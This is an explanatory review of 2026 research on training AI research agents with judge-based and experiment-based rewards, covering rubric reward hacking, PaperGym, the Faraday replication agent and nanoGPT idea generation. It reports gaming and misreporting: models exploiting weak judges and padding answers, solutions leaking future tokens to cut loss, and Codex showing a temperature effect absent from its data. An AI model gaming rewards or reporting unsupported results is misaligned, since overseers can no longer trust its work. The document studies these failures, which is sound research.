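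Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect at the data company Scale AI. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

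Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations, confirmed that the answers had become worse. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest on it after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while its training reward kept rising. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge to a similar degree.

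The judges made three kinds of errors: they passed a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, credited claims the answer never made, or accepted a related topic instead of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. All three could easily occur when grading replications. For example, a judge might pass code that contains one baseline when the criterion requires two.

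### Rubrics that reward length

Even a perfect judge would miss whatever its rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare a model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

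In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The example criteria that Starace and colleagues print also check that something is present, such as code, a completed run or a result. An agent trained on them might learn to write a lot of code and run a reduced version of every experiment.

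These experiments are limited by having only one training run per setup, a panel of language models that may have their own biases, and answers that were short texts rather than code repositories. But the same panel produced both preference figures, so a difference in judging ability can't explain why they point in opposite directions.

Several remedies exist, and they address different parts of the problem:

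- A stronger judge reduces errors, at a price. At $66 per submission, grading a group of eight attempts at one paper would cost $528 for a single update.
- Stopping early limits the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues sample answers that the model writes with the rubric in view and measure how likely the same model would be to write them without it. Once that likelihood stops rising, training has usually stopped helping. This signal peaked within 100 updates of the panel's score in every run and needs no outside judge.
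- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each update, so the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

Dropping criteria at random does little about missing criteria, because it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. Testing any remedy also requires knowing when hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a model starts to exploit them.

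Models can still be trained on replication. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, using automatically written rubrics and a judge that they checked against human rankings.

### PaperGym: rewards for research plans

Grading a research plan takes much less compute than grading a replication, because nothing has to run. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 20,000 papers in computer science, physics and economics into planning tasks. A language model splits each paper into its goal, background, method and experimental design. The goal and background become the question, and the method and design become a reference answer. Each paper has ten grading criteria, which cover the proposed method and the experiments to test it.

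If the parts weren't kept separate, a model could earn credit by rephrasing the question. Wang and colleagues had a judge model mark the criteria that a reader could infer from the question alone. These made up 3.7% of all criteria, compared with 12% to 34% in existing datasets.

Training has two stages. In the first, called self-distillation, the model writes plans without seeing the rubric, while a copy of it that can see the rubric indicates which next words it would favour. The model learns to match those preferences. The second stage is GRPO, with eight plans per question and the reward

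r = 0.7 × (share of the ten specific criteria met) + 0.3 × (share of seven general criteria met)

The general criteria cover qualities such as detail, justification and cost. A plan that meets four specific and five general criteria earns 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49.

The table shows scores for the largest model Wang and colleagues trained, which has eight billion parameters, and for two much stronger models. The average covers five benchmarks, including ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions.

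| Model | Average of five benchmarks | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 33.7 | 66.7 |
| Trained to imitate the reference answers | 32.8 | 67.5 |
| Self-distillation only | 35.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO only | 35.9 | 71.0 |
| Self-distillation, then GRPO | 38.6 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.5 | 76.5 |

Imitation didn't help on average, perhaps because a research question has many good answers and each paper contains only one. The full method added 4.8 points. The small model trailed Kimi K2.6 by 13 points on average and by a wide margin on every benchmark that tests planning directly, though it beat Kimi on ResearchQA, the result Wang and colleagues emphasise.

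All these scores also come from a judge model grading against a rubric, and training can inflate such scores. The judge used for the reward was weak. It was a frozen copy of the model being trained, and its verdicts matched Kimi K2.6's in nearly 80% of cases, which is roughly how often the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments agreed with the panel.

*PaperGym* reports reward hacking in an appendix. Three stronger models compared plans from a 1.7-billion-parameter model before and after training, without using the paper-specific rubrics. The table shows how often they preferred the plans written after training.

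| Quality judged | After self-distillation | After GRPO as well |
|---|---|---|
| Novel insight | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Goal alignment | 66.0% | 71.1% |
| Scientific soundness | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Execution quality | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| Overall | 73.6% | 68.2% |

GRPO raised this model's average rubric score from 25.3 to 27.8, yet the judges liked its plans less overall. Wang and colleagues explain that the model wrote longer, and therefore more complicated, plans to match more criteria, and that most criteria concern the novelty of the method. The trained model was still better than the untrained one, so the reward was useful, but the reinforcement-learning stage seems to have made the plans less sound while making them appear more novel.

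### What a reward for plans can't check

Better rubrics could correct some of that imbalance, but no rubric can establish whether a plan would work. A plan for a new optimizer with sensible baselines and all the right controls would earn the same reward whether the optimizer turned out to be faster or slower than the standard one. A rubric also can't test the plan's practical assumptions, such as whether the training run fits in memory or the effect is large enough to detect with three random seeds.

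The criteria also favour the approach used in each paper. If a paper reduces a model's errors by changing its architecture, a plan to clean the training data instead might fail most of the specific criteria, even if it would reduce errors more. The judge may give credit for a different approach of equal quality, but only where a criterion's wording allows it.

Published papers are also a skewed sample of research ideas. Researchers seldom write up plausible ideas that they tried and abandoned, so a model trained this way is trained on few plans that look convincing but fail.

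## Faraday: an agent trained to replicate figures from papers

Replica is a set of training tasks that Falck and colleagues introduced in August 2026. Each task removes one results figure from a published paper, and the agent must reproduce the figure by running its own experiments. Running an experiment may reveal a false assumption in a research plan that would otherwise go unnoticed. The team works at Inherent, a start-up for which former DeepMind researchers raised $50 million, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI*.

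Faraday is Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, trained on these tasks with a modified version of GRPO. It scores higher on Replica than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A judge model assigns both the training reward and the Replica scores, so the result depends on the judge's accuracy.

### One figure in one hour

Replica has 310 tasks from 100 papers. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to science, such as weather forecasting or the search for new materials. The agent gets the figure's caption and a copy of the paper with the figure removed. It has one hour and one-seventh of a GPU. It may use the internet, but not to access the original paper or any code based on it.

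At the end, the agent submits a plot and a write-up, and it scores zero if it made up the results. If the original experiment was too large to run, the agent may run a smaller version and explain the change, but it loses points for shrinking an experiment it could have run in full.

Replicating one figure is a much smaller task than replicating a whole paper, as PaperBench requires, which makes large-scale training practical. Each update used ten tasks with eight rollouts each, so the 659 updates required about 53,000 rollouts. Each rollout had a time limit of 30 minutes for the first 382 updates and an hour after that. The experiments therefore took at most about 37,000 hours on GPU slices, or 5,300 hours on whole GPUs, not counting compute for the language models themselves.

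Falck and colleagues estimate that three large machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year. Some published results don't replicate, so a larger collection would need a judge that can recognise an honest failure to replicate. The current tasks mostly avoid this problem because they come from well-regarded, highly cited papers.

### The rubric and the judge

For each task, a language model writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. The judge grades five qualities: whether the plot has the right form, whether it reproduces the paper's claim, whether the code follows the paper's method, how thorough the experiments are, and whether the agent worked honestly. The scores run from 0 to 1, unlike PaperBench's pass-or-fail criteria, and the rubric gives examples of work that would earn particular scores.

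One of the papers, from 2002, is about the LSTM, an older type of neural network with a built-in memory. It reports that extra connections called peepholes help the network learn precise timing with less training. In the rubric for one of its figures, an agent gets 0 for the claim if it makes up the curves, or if its results contradict the paper and it doesn't acknowledge this. It gets 0.5 if it shows an advantage for peepholes at only one time interval and states that limitation, and 1 if it shows a clear advantage at several intervals. It can also get 1 if its experiment was too small to reproduce the result, as long as it still shows the comparison and states the problem clearly.

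The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex. It can inspect the files, follow how the work developed and rerun the code. A simple program could do part of this job. Hans and Bilionis note in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) that papers in scientific machine learning typically make computational claims, such as an error below 5%. But, as with PaperBench, a matching number can come from the wrong method.

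A judge model may also score the same work differently on different occasions. Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in judges to study reward hacking, describe a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise, which varies from one judgement to the next, harms GRPO training because eight equally good rollouts get slightly different scores, and the model learns from differences in score that don't reflect quality. For the last part of training, Falck and colleagues averaged three judgements per rollout, which cuts the variance of independent noise to a third. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because bias is the same in every judgement.

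They also tested a simpler judge, which used the same model but one general prompt for all tasks. It needed eight judgements to reduce noise to the level that the rubric judge reached with three, so its noise was about 2.7 times as large relative to the real differences between rollouts.

Narrower questions can make a judge even more consistent. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded software fixes on small yes-or-no criteria, five times each. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria, all five verdicts agreed in 98% of cases. The quality of an experiment's design would be hard to break into questions that small.

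### Credit for the turns that mattered

A Faraday rollout has about 50 turns. In each turn, the model writes some text and usually takes an action. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn the same advantage, so a turn that chooses the experiment gets no more weight than one that lists the files in a folder. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, estimates that with 100 turns and a reward of 0 or 1, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower than in a single-turn task. Routine turns are part of the cause because, according to *Drowning in Routine* (2026), they add noise to the update but no useful signal on average.

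*Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO training often collapsed abruptly on tasks with many turns. Removing the division by the standard deviation didn't prevent this, nor did removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Falck and colleagues have the judge give each turn k a weight uₖ, and they multiply the rollout's advantage by this weight. They first rescale the weights so that

Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

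where nₖ is the number of tokens in turn k. This redistributes the credit within a rollout without changing the overall size of the update.

For example, a rollout with an advantage of +1 might have three turns of 100, 300 and 600 tokens. If the judge gives the first turn four times the weight of the others, the rescaled weights are 3.08, 0.77 and 0.77. Each token in the first turn then gets an advantage of +3.08, and every other token gets +0.77. The weights can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one, so a good decision in a below-average rollout still becomes less likely, and a high weight makes this effect stronger.

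To test the method, the team took a late version of Faraday and continued training it with and without the per-turn weights. The reward kept rising with the weights but collapsed after about 50 updates without them. The weights therefore mattered at that stage, but the first 490 updates had worked with equal credit for every turn.

The judge gave more credit to the early and middle parts of a rollout and to turns that delegated work to the coding agent. This weighting is plausible, but it rests only on the judge's assessment of what mattered. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more cautious method, in which a judge compares successful and failed rollouts and proposes a segment that may have made the difference. The segment gets extra credit only if its estimated effect is positive.

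### A small model that directs a larger one

Faraday plans its experiments, delegates the programming to a coding agent and decides what to do with the results. The coding agent can't see the task or Faraday's earlier reasoning, so Faraday has to explain in each request what to build and what resources are available. The coding agent used GPT-5.4 mini for the first 382 updates and GPT-5.5 after that. The team estimates that GPT-5.5 is at least 100 times larger than Faraday.

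Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, had already trained an eight-billion-parameter model to direct larger ones. They found that models without this training delegate poorly. GPT-5 gave a disproportionate share of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. The training reward was zero for a wrong answer, and otherwise depended on factors such as cost, speed and the user's preferences.

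The trained model scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. Because those questions have known answers, the score doesn't depend on a judge's view of what makes good research, so it is good evidence that a small model can learn to direct larger ones.

A version of Faraday trained only with GPT-5.4 mini as its coding agent did better on the test tasks when GPT-5.5 did the coding instead, without further training. The coding agent contributes a lot to the scores. When Falck and colleagues trained the same base model to write its own code, it did worse than Faraday after the same number of updates, despite having twice as much time per task, and its training collapsed after about 300 updates.

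The paper presents Faraday as an example of a weaker model overseeing a stronger one, a long-standing problem in AI safety. The example is limited because GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so a strong model set the standards that the small one learned. The coding agent also had no evident reason to deceive Faraday, and careless shortcuts are probably easier to catch than deliberate deception.

### Comparison with Claude and GPT-5.5

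Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, with the same one-hour limit and share of a GPU as Faraday. Each agent attempted every task eight times. Faraday had the highest average score on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks, compared with the roughly one third expected if the three agents were equally good.

The 60% is the fairer figure, because Faraday had already attempted each training task more than 200 times. On the test tasks, it beat the two rival agents by a modest 6% and 8% on average. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model was the weakest agent tested despite having the same scaffold, so the scaffold alone can't explain the improvement.

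To test whether better instructions would help GPT-5.5 as much as training helped Faraday, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the prompt for Codex over 24 rounds, using all the earlier attempts and the judge's comments. The final prompt described specific faults, such as agents stopping with more than 40 minutes left, but didn't meaningfully raise the score. Falck and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't seem able to match the gain from training. They may be right, but the prompt search used 1,920 rollouts, while training Faraday used about 53,000.

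In one of the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, the agents had to train LSTMs to produce a regular on-off signal, and training failed at first. Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. Codex, working alone, used a special starting point and extra training objectives to push the network towards the right behaviour, then selected a favourable saved version.

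Another task was to test whether a model of atomic forces fine-tuned on low-temperature data still works at high temperatures. Faraday ran this test, but Codex generated both datasets with the same function, which had no temperature setting, so its plot showed a temperature difference that wasn't in its data.

Faraday's advantage over Claude in rigor is less clear in the average scores than in these examples. On the training tasks, Faraday scored higher on the thoroughness of its experiments, the paper's claim and the form of the plot. It only matched Claude on following the paper's method and on honesty, the two qualities that the examples illustrate best.

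For four of the papers, the original authors reviewed Faraday's versions of their figures and gave mixed opinions. One author praised how closely the code followed an equation in the paper. Another comment was that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

### How far people agree with the judge

Faraday had trained to score well with this judge, and its rivals hadn't. It is therefore important to know whether people would rank the work the same way. In one study, 19 participants ranked attempts at ten of the training tasks, with six attempts per task. Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

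τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the simpler judge | 0.46 | 73% |
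| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge agrees with a person on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This may understate how well it usually does, because the team chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed most. The participants often disagreed with each other too, but a judge could exceed the 0.30 agreement between two people. Each person's ranking reflects some individual quirks, so a judge that captured only what experts have in common should agree with a person more often than another person does.

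The study also doesn't establish that the rubric judge agrees with people more often than the simpler judge does. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

The judge agrees with itself much more than with people, which suggests that it has fairly stable preferences that people only partly share. In Wang and colleagues' formula, this is bias, which training would reinforce. The rubrics may add to this bias. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes evidence that rubrics are consistent when one model writes them but differ greatly between models. If one model writes every rubric, its preferences can affect the whole training run.

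In a second study, 11 participants ranked sets of three attempts, one each by Faraday, Claude and Codex, without knowing which was which. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, or 71%. A set was eligible only if the judge had already scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals. The rankings make it unlikely that Faraday's biggest wins come only from fooling the judge. They don't establish that people would prefer Faraday on an average task, where its lead is much smaller, or that people would agree with the judge when it strongly prefers Claude. The team acknowledges the first limitation and calls for a larger study with randomly selected tasks.

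A cheaper check would be to have other models judge the experiments too, using a panel like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used or a single stronger judge like the one in *Rubric Dropout*. A judge from another company would also address a possible bias. GPT-5.5 both wrote the code for Faraday's experiments and judged them, so its scores may have favored that code over Claude's.

### Altered papers and larger experiments

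An agent replicating a figure can usually find the expected result in the paper. It can therefore keep adjusting its experiment until that result appears, which a researcher working on an open question can't do.

Falck and colleagues tested Faraday on less familiar results by having Claude Opus 4.8 create two altered versions of each of ten papers, one with the same claim but a different dataset or setting, and one with a different claim, usually the opposite. Faraday scored higher than Codex on 19 of these 20 tasks. The team describes this as innovation only "in a weak sense" and warns that it did not validate the judge on altered papers.

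Scores on the reversed claims are also hard to interpret, because an agent could score well in two ways. One altered paper says that a correction step in Adam, a widely used optimizer, is unnecessary, although in the original experiment training could become unstable without it. A careful agent would probably reproduce the original result and report that the altered claim is wrong. An agent trained to reproduce claims might instead look for settings that make the false claim appear true. It would be worth reading the runs to see which Faraday did.

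The other test gave Faraday and Claude up to eight hours and eight GPUs for each of eight new tasks. Faraday had the higher average score and won five tasks. Each agent had only one attempt per task, and if the two were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five tasks 36% of the time. The judge was also unvalidated at this scale, and the team says a stronger claim would need more tasks and a better check of the judge. The result is encouraging for an agent that trained on runs of at most an hour, but it is weak evidence that Faraday is better than Claude at large experiments.

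### Judging the work instead of a metric

Falck and colleagues argue that discoveries made by optimising a metric rarely generalise. This is partly true. A program tuned to one Kaggle test set may owe part of its score to luck, and a faster optimizer for one graphics chip may not help on another. But some discoveries do generalise, such as the AIME scaffold that Du and colleagues' agent wrote, which also worked on problems from other years.

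An agent can also learn a general skill from solutions that don't generalise themselves. A program for detecting insults is useless for classifying leaves, but checking the data before training a model is useful for both tasks. Replica doesn't directly reward generalisation either, because most of its tasks are to reproduce a paper's result in the original setting or a smaller version of it.

A stronger reason to use a judge is that much research has no suitable metric, so an agent must decide for itself whether its work is improving. Faraday never sees the judge's score during a task. The team took nine random test tasks, picked the best of eight runs on each, and had the judge score the plots Faraday made along the way. The scores rose in steps as Faraday built on earlier findings. The team interprets this as a sign that Faraday has learned to value discoveries for their own sake, but picking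 the best runs also favours runs that improved.

They also suggest that judging a complete run afterwards may reduce reward hacking. A metric must be defined in advance, so the agent has a fixed target to exploit, whereas they describe a judge that reviews the whole run as a moving target. This seems plausible, because a judge that can read the code may notice a trick that nobody anticipated.

However, Replica's rubrics are also written in advance, and a judge's weaknesses can be quite stable. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where judges also graded finished answers, the mix of errors that the models exploited barely changed during training. A model can learn to exploit weaknesses that stay the same for hundreds of updates.

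Falck and colleagues leave open whether their approach will reduce reward hacking at a larger scale. Faraday's honesty scores provide little evidence so far that it will, since they are about the same as those of Claude, which was not trained on Replica.

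## Training on experiment results: the nanoGPT and GRPO research tasks

When a research problem has an agreed metric, the reward can come from the measured result of an experiment instead of from a judge. Si, Yang and colleagues at Stanford University took this approach in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, released in January 2026 and later presented at ICML. They had language models propose better ways to train other language models, ran each proposal as an experiment, and used the result as the reward. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward but not the highest reward, which usually matters more in research.

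### Two tasks and the system that runs them

In the pre-training task, the model sees a program that trains a 124-million-parameter language model on web text, and it proposes a change. The program comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. To keep all experiments the same length, Si and colleagues fixed the training time at 25 minutes and set the reward to

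r = 1 / loss

The unchanged program reaches a loss of 3.255, which is a reward of 0.307.

The post-training task starts from a program that uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition mathematics. The reward is the highest validation accuracy reached within a fixed training time, and the unchanged program reaches 48.0%. GRPO is the method that the ideas should improve, and Si and colleagues also use it to train the model that proposes the ideas.

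An idea may change anything from the learning rate to the network's architecture. The model describes it in ordinary language, and an automated executor with three parts does the rest:

- The implementer asks a coding model for ten versions of the code change at once. If a version doesn't fit the original files, the coding model sees the error and revises it, at most twice. The implementer keeps the first version that fits.
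- The scheduler regularly checks for new programs, finds free GPUs and submits the jobs.
- The worker runs the training and uploads the results.

The implementer doesn't test whether the program runs, so an ordinary bug ends the experiment and the idea gets a reward of 0, however good it was. The share of ideas that produce a result depends heavily on the coding model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own ideas, 90% of the pre-training ideas and 84% of the post-training ideas produced a result. When GPT-5 coded the same ideas, the rates were 78% and 42%.

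A language model is supposed to predict each token from only the ones before it. Several early solutions broke this rule, perhaps unintentionally, by changing the attention mechanism, which lets the network look at other tokens. The network could then see the tokens it had to predict, which lowers the loss even if the network has learned nothing. Si and colleagues froze the evaluation settings and wrote a validation function that predicts one token at a time, so there are no future tokens to see. In the post-training task, they moved the validation code to a separate file that the executor can't access. These measures prevent tampering, but the reward and the reported score still come from the same data, as they apparently did in the study of twelve Kaggle competitions.

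### What evolutionary search found

Before training any model on these rewards, Si and colleagues tried evolutionary search with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each round had 50 ideas for post-training or 80 for pre-training. After the first round, half of the ideas were variants of earlier ones that had beaten the starting program, and the other half had to differ from earlier ideas. The share of variants then grew. The table shows the best results after ten rounds.

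| Task | Starting program | Best from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training comes from a Stanford course that assigned the same problem. The 0.6-point lead over the best student could easily be luck, because the comparison uses the best of many scores on a validation set. The gain over the starting program is much too large to be luck.

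For pre-training, the human result is the speedrun record as of December 2025, more than nine times as fast as the program from the search. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, by which time the record was 1.43 minutes. Ten rounds of search are a small effort by comparison. On the other hand, METR points out that ideas from the contest may be in the models' training data, which should have helped them. (The starting program reached 3.255 within 25 minutes during the search but took 35.9 minutes to reach 3.28 in the final timing, presumably because the hardware differed.)

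A language model sorted the ideas into tuning, which only changes existing settings, and algorithmic ideas, which need new code.

| Task | Model | Share of tuning ideas | Best tuning idea | Best algorithmic idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | GPT-5 | 5.0% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Post-training (accuracy) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Post-training (accuracy) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
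| Pre-training (loss) | GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Pre-training (loss) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Pre-training (loss) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.147 | 3.141 |

Most ideas were algorithmic, but the best post-training result counts as tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler update, without GRPO's cap on the size of each step, worked better in this setup, and then tuned the details. In the code changes that Si and colleagues print, the model selects this update with a setting that the starting program apparently already had. In pre-training, Claude Opus 4.5's best solution combined several architecture changes with tuning and an average of the network's weights over time. Still, the best of its 70 or so tuning ideas came within 0.006 of the best of its about 730 algorithmic ones.

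Algorithmic ideas were also riskier. In pre-training, GPT-5's algorithmic ideas had an average loss of 3.894, compared with 3.254 for its tuning ideas, although its best algorithmic idea did better than any of its tuning ideas. A few algorithmic ideas resembled very recent research. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested mixing each token with the preceding two or three tokens before every attention layer, which is close to a design that a researcher had published within the previous three months.

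Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, while the other two models levelled off early. Si and colleagues did not test whether any of the winning ideas also help larger models or work on other data.

### An average that stayed below the starting point

For reinforcement learning, Si and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, with ordinary GRPO. Every prompt was the same and contained the starting program and a request for ideas. Each group had 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pre-training. Each pre-training experiment needs eight GPUs, so a full group occupied 1,024 GPUs at once. The 68 epochs of pre-training experiments add up to about 8,700 runs and as much as 29,000 GPU-hours.

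| Task | Average reward at the start | Average reward at the end | Reward of the unchanged program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, 40 epochs | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.480 |
| Pre-training, 68 epochs | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.307 |

Si and colleagues describe the pre-training result as a fall in the average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. Those numbers are the reciprocals of the average rewards, which count every failed experiment as 0, so they don't show the loss of a network trained with a typical idea.

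Counting failures as 0 also makes it hard to tell whether the ideas got better, because fewer crashes could account for the whole average gain. If every idea that ran had matched the starting program, the average reward in pre-training would be 0.307 times the share of ideas that ran. A rise in that share from 63% to 80% would then explain the whole improvement. In post-training, a rise from 53% to 71% would do the same. The true shares may differ somewhat, because some ideas beat the starting program and others made it worse.

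The best reward in each epoch went up and down without a clear trend in either task.

### How easy ideas crowd out the rest

Si and colleagues compared the 30% of ideas with the longest thinking to the 30% with the shortest over the first 20 epochs. The ideas with longer thinking were consistently less likely to run. Their explanation is that long thinking tends to produce complicated ideas, which the executor is more likely to get wrong.

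The arithmetic of GRPO does the rest. Suppose 63% of the pre-training ideas in a group run and roughly match the starting program. The average reward is 0.194 and the standard deviation about 0.148, which gives these advantages:

| Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | 0 | −1.31 |
| A trivial change reaches a loss of 3.25 | 0.308 | +0.77 |
| An excellent idea reaches a loss of 3.14 | 0.318 | +0.84 |

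When both run, an idea as good as the best one from the evolutionary search earns barely more reward than a trivial change. If the trivial change runs 95% of the time and the excellent idea 40% of the time, their average advantages are +0.67 and −0.45, so training makes the excellent idea less likely. To match the trivial change's average reward, the excellent idea would have to reach a loss of about 1.4, far lower than a network this small can achieve.

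The effect gets stronger as training continues. Once 80% of the ideas run successfully, a crash has an advantage of −2.0, so training discourages difficult ideas even more.

That fits what Si and colleagues saw. At the start of reinforcement learning on the nanoGPT pre-training task, 51 of the 128 ideas in an epoch were one of two simple changes: replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm, another method of rescaling the signals inside the network, or averaging the network's weights over time. At epoch 68, 119 of the 128 ideas were one of these changes. The model's thinking before each idea also became much shorter, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes it longer.

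Averaging the weights is sensible and was part of Claude Opus 4.5's best solution. But 119 experiments tested versions of only two changes, leaving nine for everything else, and the best score among such similar versions depends largely on the random seed.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task and stopped each one early:

- They added ideas and results from the previous epoch to the prompt, which brought no significant improvement.
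- They paid a small bonus for longer output. The model kept thinking at length, but its total reward didn't rise.
- They penalised ideas that shared many words with those of the previous epoch. The ideas stayed varied, but the reward rose no faster than before.

Short trials like these can't rule the remedies out. They do suggest that variety in wording or length isn't enough by itself.

This kind of narrowing is a known problem with GRPO. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that GRPO can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it given many attempts. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar narrowing even when the model's weights never changed. They let agents edit training programs for 500 rounds and keep whatever improved a metric. The agents kept changing different lines of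 code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%.

By round 300, the gains on the agents' own metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on separate tests. In one task closely resembling the nanoGPT one, the agents lowered the loss by 0.142 on the text they were optimising for and by 0.058 on other text. Part of that gap may reflect how different the other text was. One method prevented about 69% of the decline in variety by combining a push towards neglected kinds of change, a memory of recent edits and an occasional check on separate data.

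### Why the best result counts for more

A chatbot's average answer matters because every answer goes to a user. Failed research attempts use some computing time, but a researcher, like the search in OpenMLE, can discard them and keep the best result, which everyone can then reuse.

The average therefore matters more when a laboratory can afford fewer experiments. If one idea in 100 is a breakthrough, a batch of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one, while a batch of five has a 5% chance. A laboratory that can afford only five very large training runs has good reason to prefer reliable ideas. But small experiments like those in the nanoGPT task are meant to filter ideas before anyone spends that much, and testing the same two ideas repeatedly isn't much use for that.

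### Rewarding the best of several attempts

One response is to train the model for the highest reward among k attempts instead of the average. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) develops this objective, called max@k. In a simplified version, each attempt is credited with the amount by which it raises the group's best score. If three attempts make the same trivial change and earn 0.308, and a fourth earns 0.318, the fourth gets a credit of 0.010 and the other three get nothing. An attempt that crashes also gets nothing, so trying a risky idea earns no less credit than repeating the trivial change.

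When a model is rewarded for the best of several attempts, varying its attempts can be the best strategy. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the optimal policy for this objective remains random, whereas ordinary training favours a single best answer.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested a related method, Team-GRPO, which rewards a set of answers as a whole. On open-ended writing prompts, ten answers contained an average of 4.55 distinct ones with Team-GRPO and 3.51 with GRPO. Team-GRPO also scored higher on a measure that combines novelty and quality. Scoring answers to writing prompts takes much less compute than scoring training runs, so this shows that the objective can preserve variety, but not that it leads to better research ideas.

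### Training on a single problem

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, go further and train a model on one open problem, only to find one excellent solution to it. It doesn't matter if the model is useless afterwards. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses the entropic objective that Frontis-MA1 also uses, which gives most of the credit to the best attempts. It also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, choosing the solution s with the highest value of

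Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has achieved, P(s) is higher for solutions that rank well, n(s) is the number of times the system has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c sets the weight of exploration. Solutions the system has rarely used get a bonus that shrinks with use.

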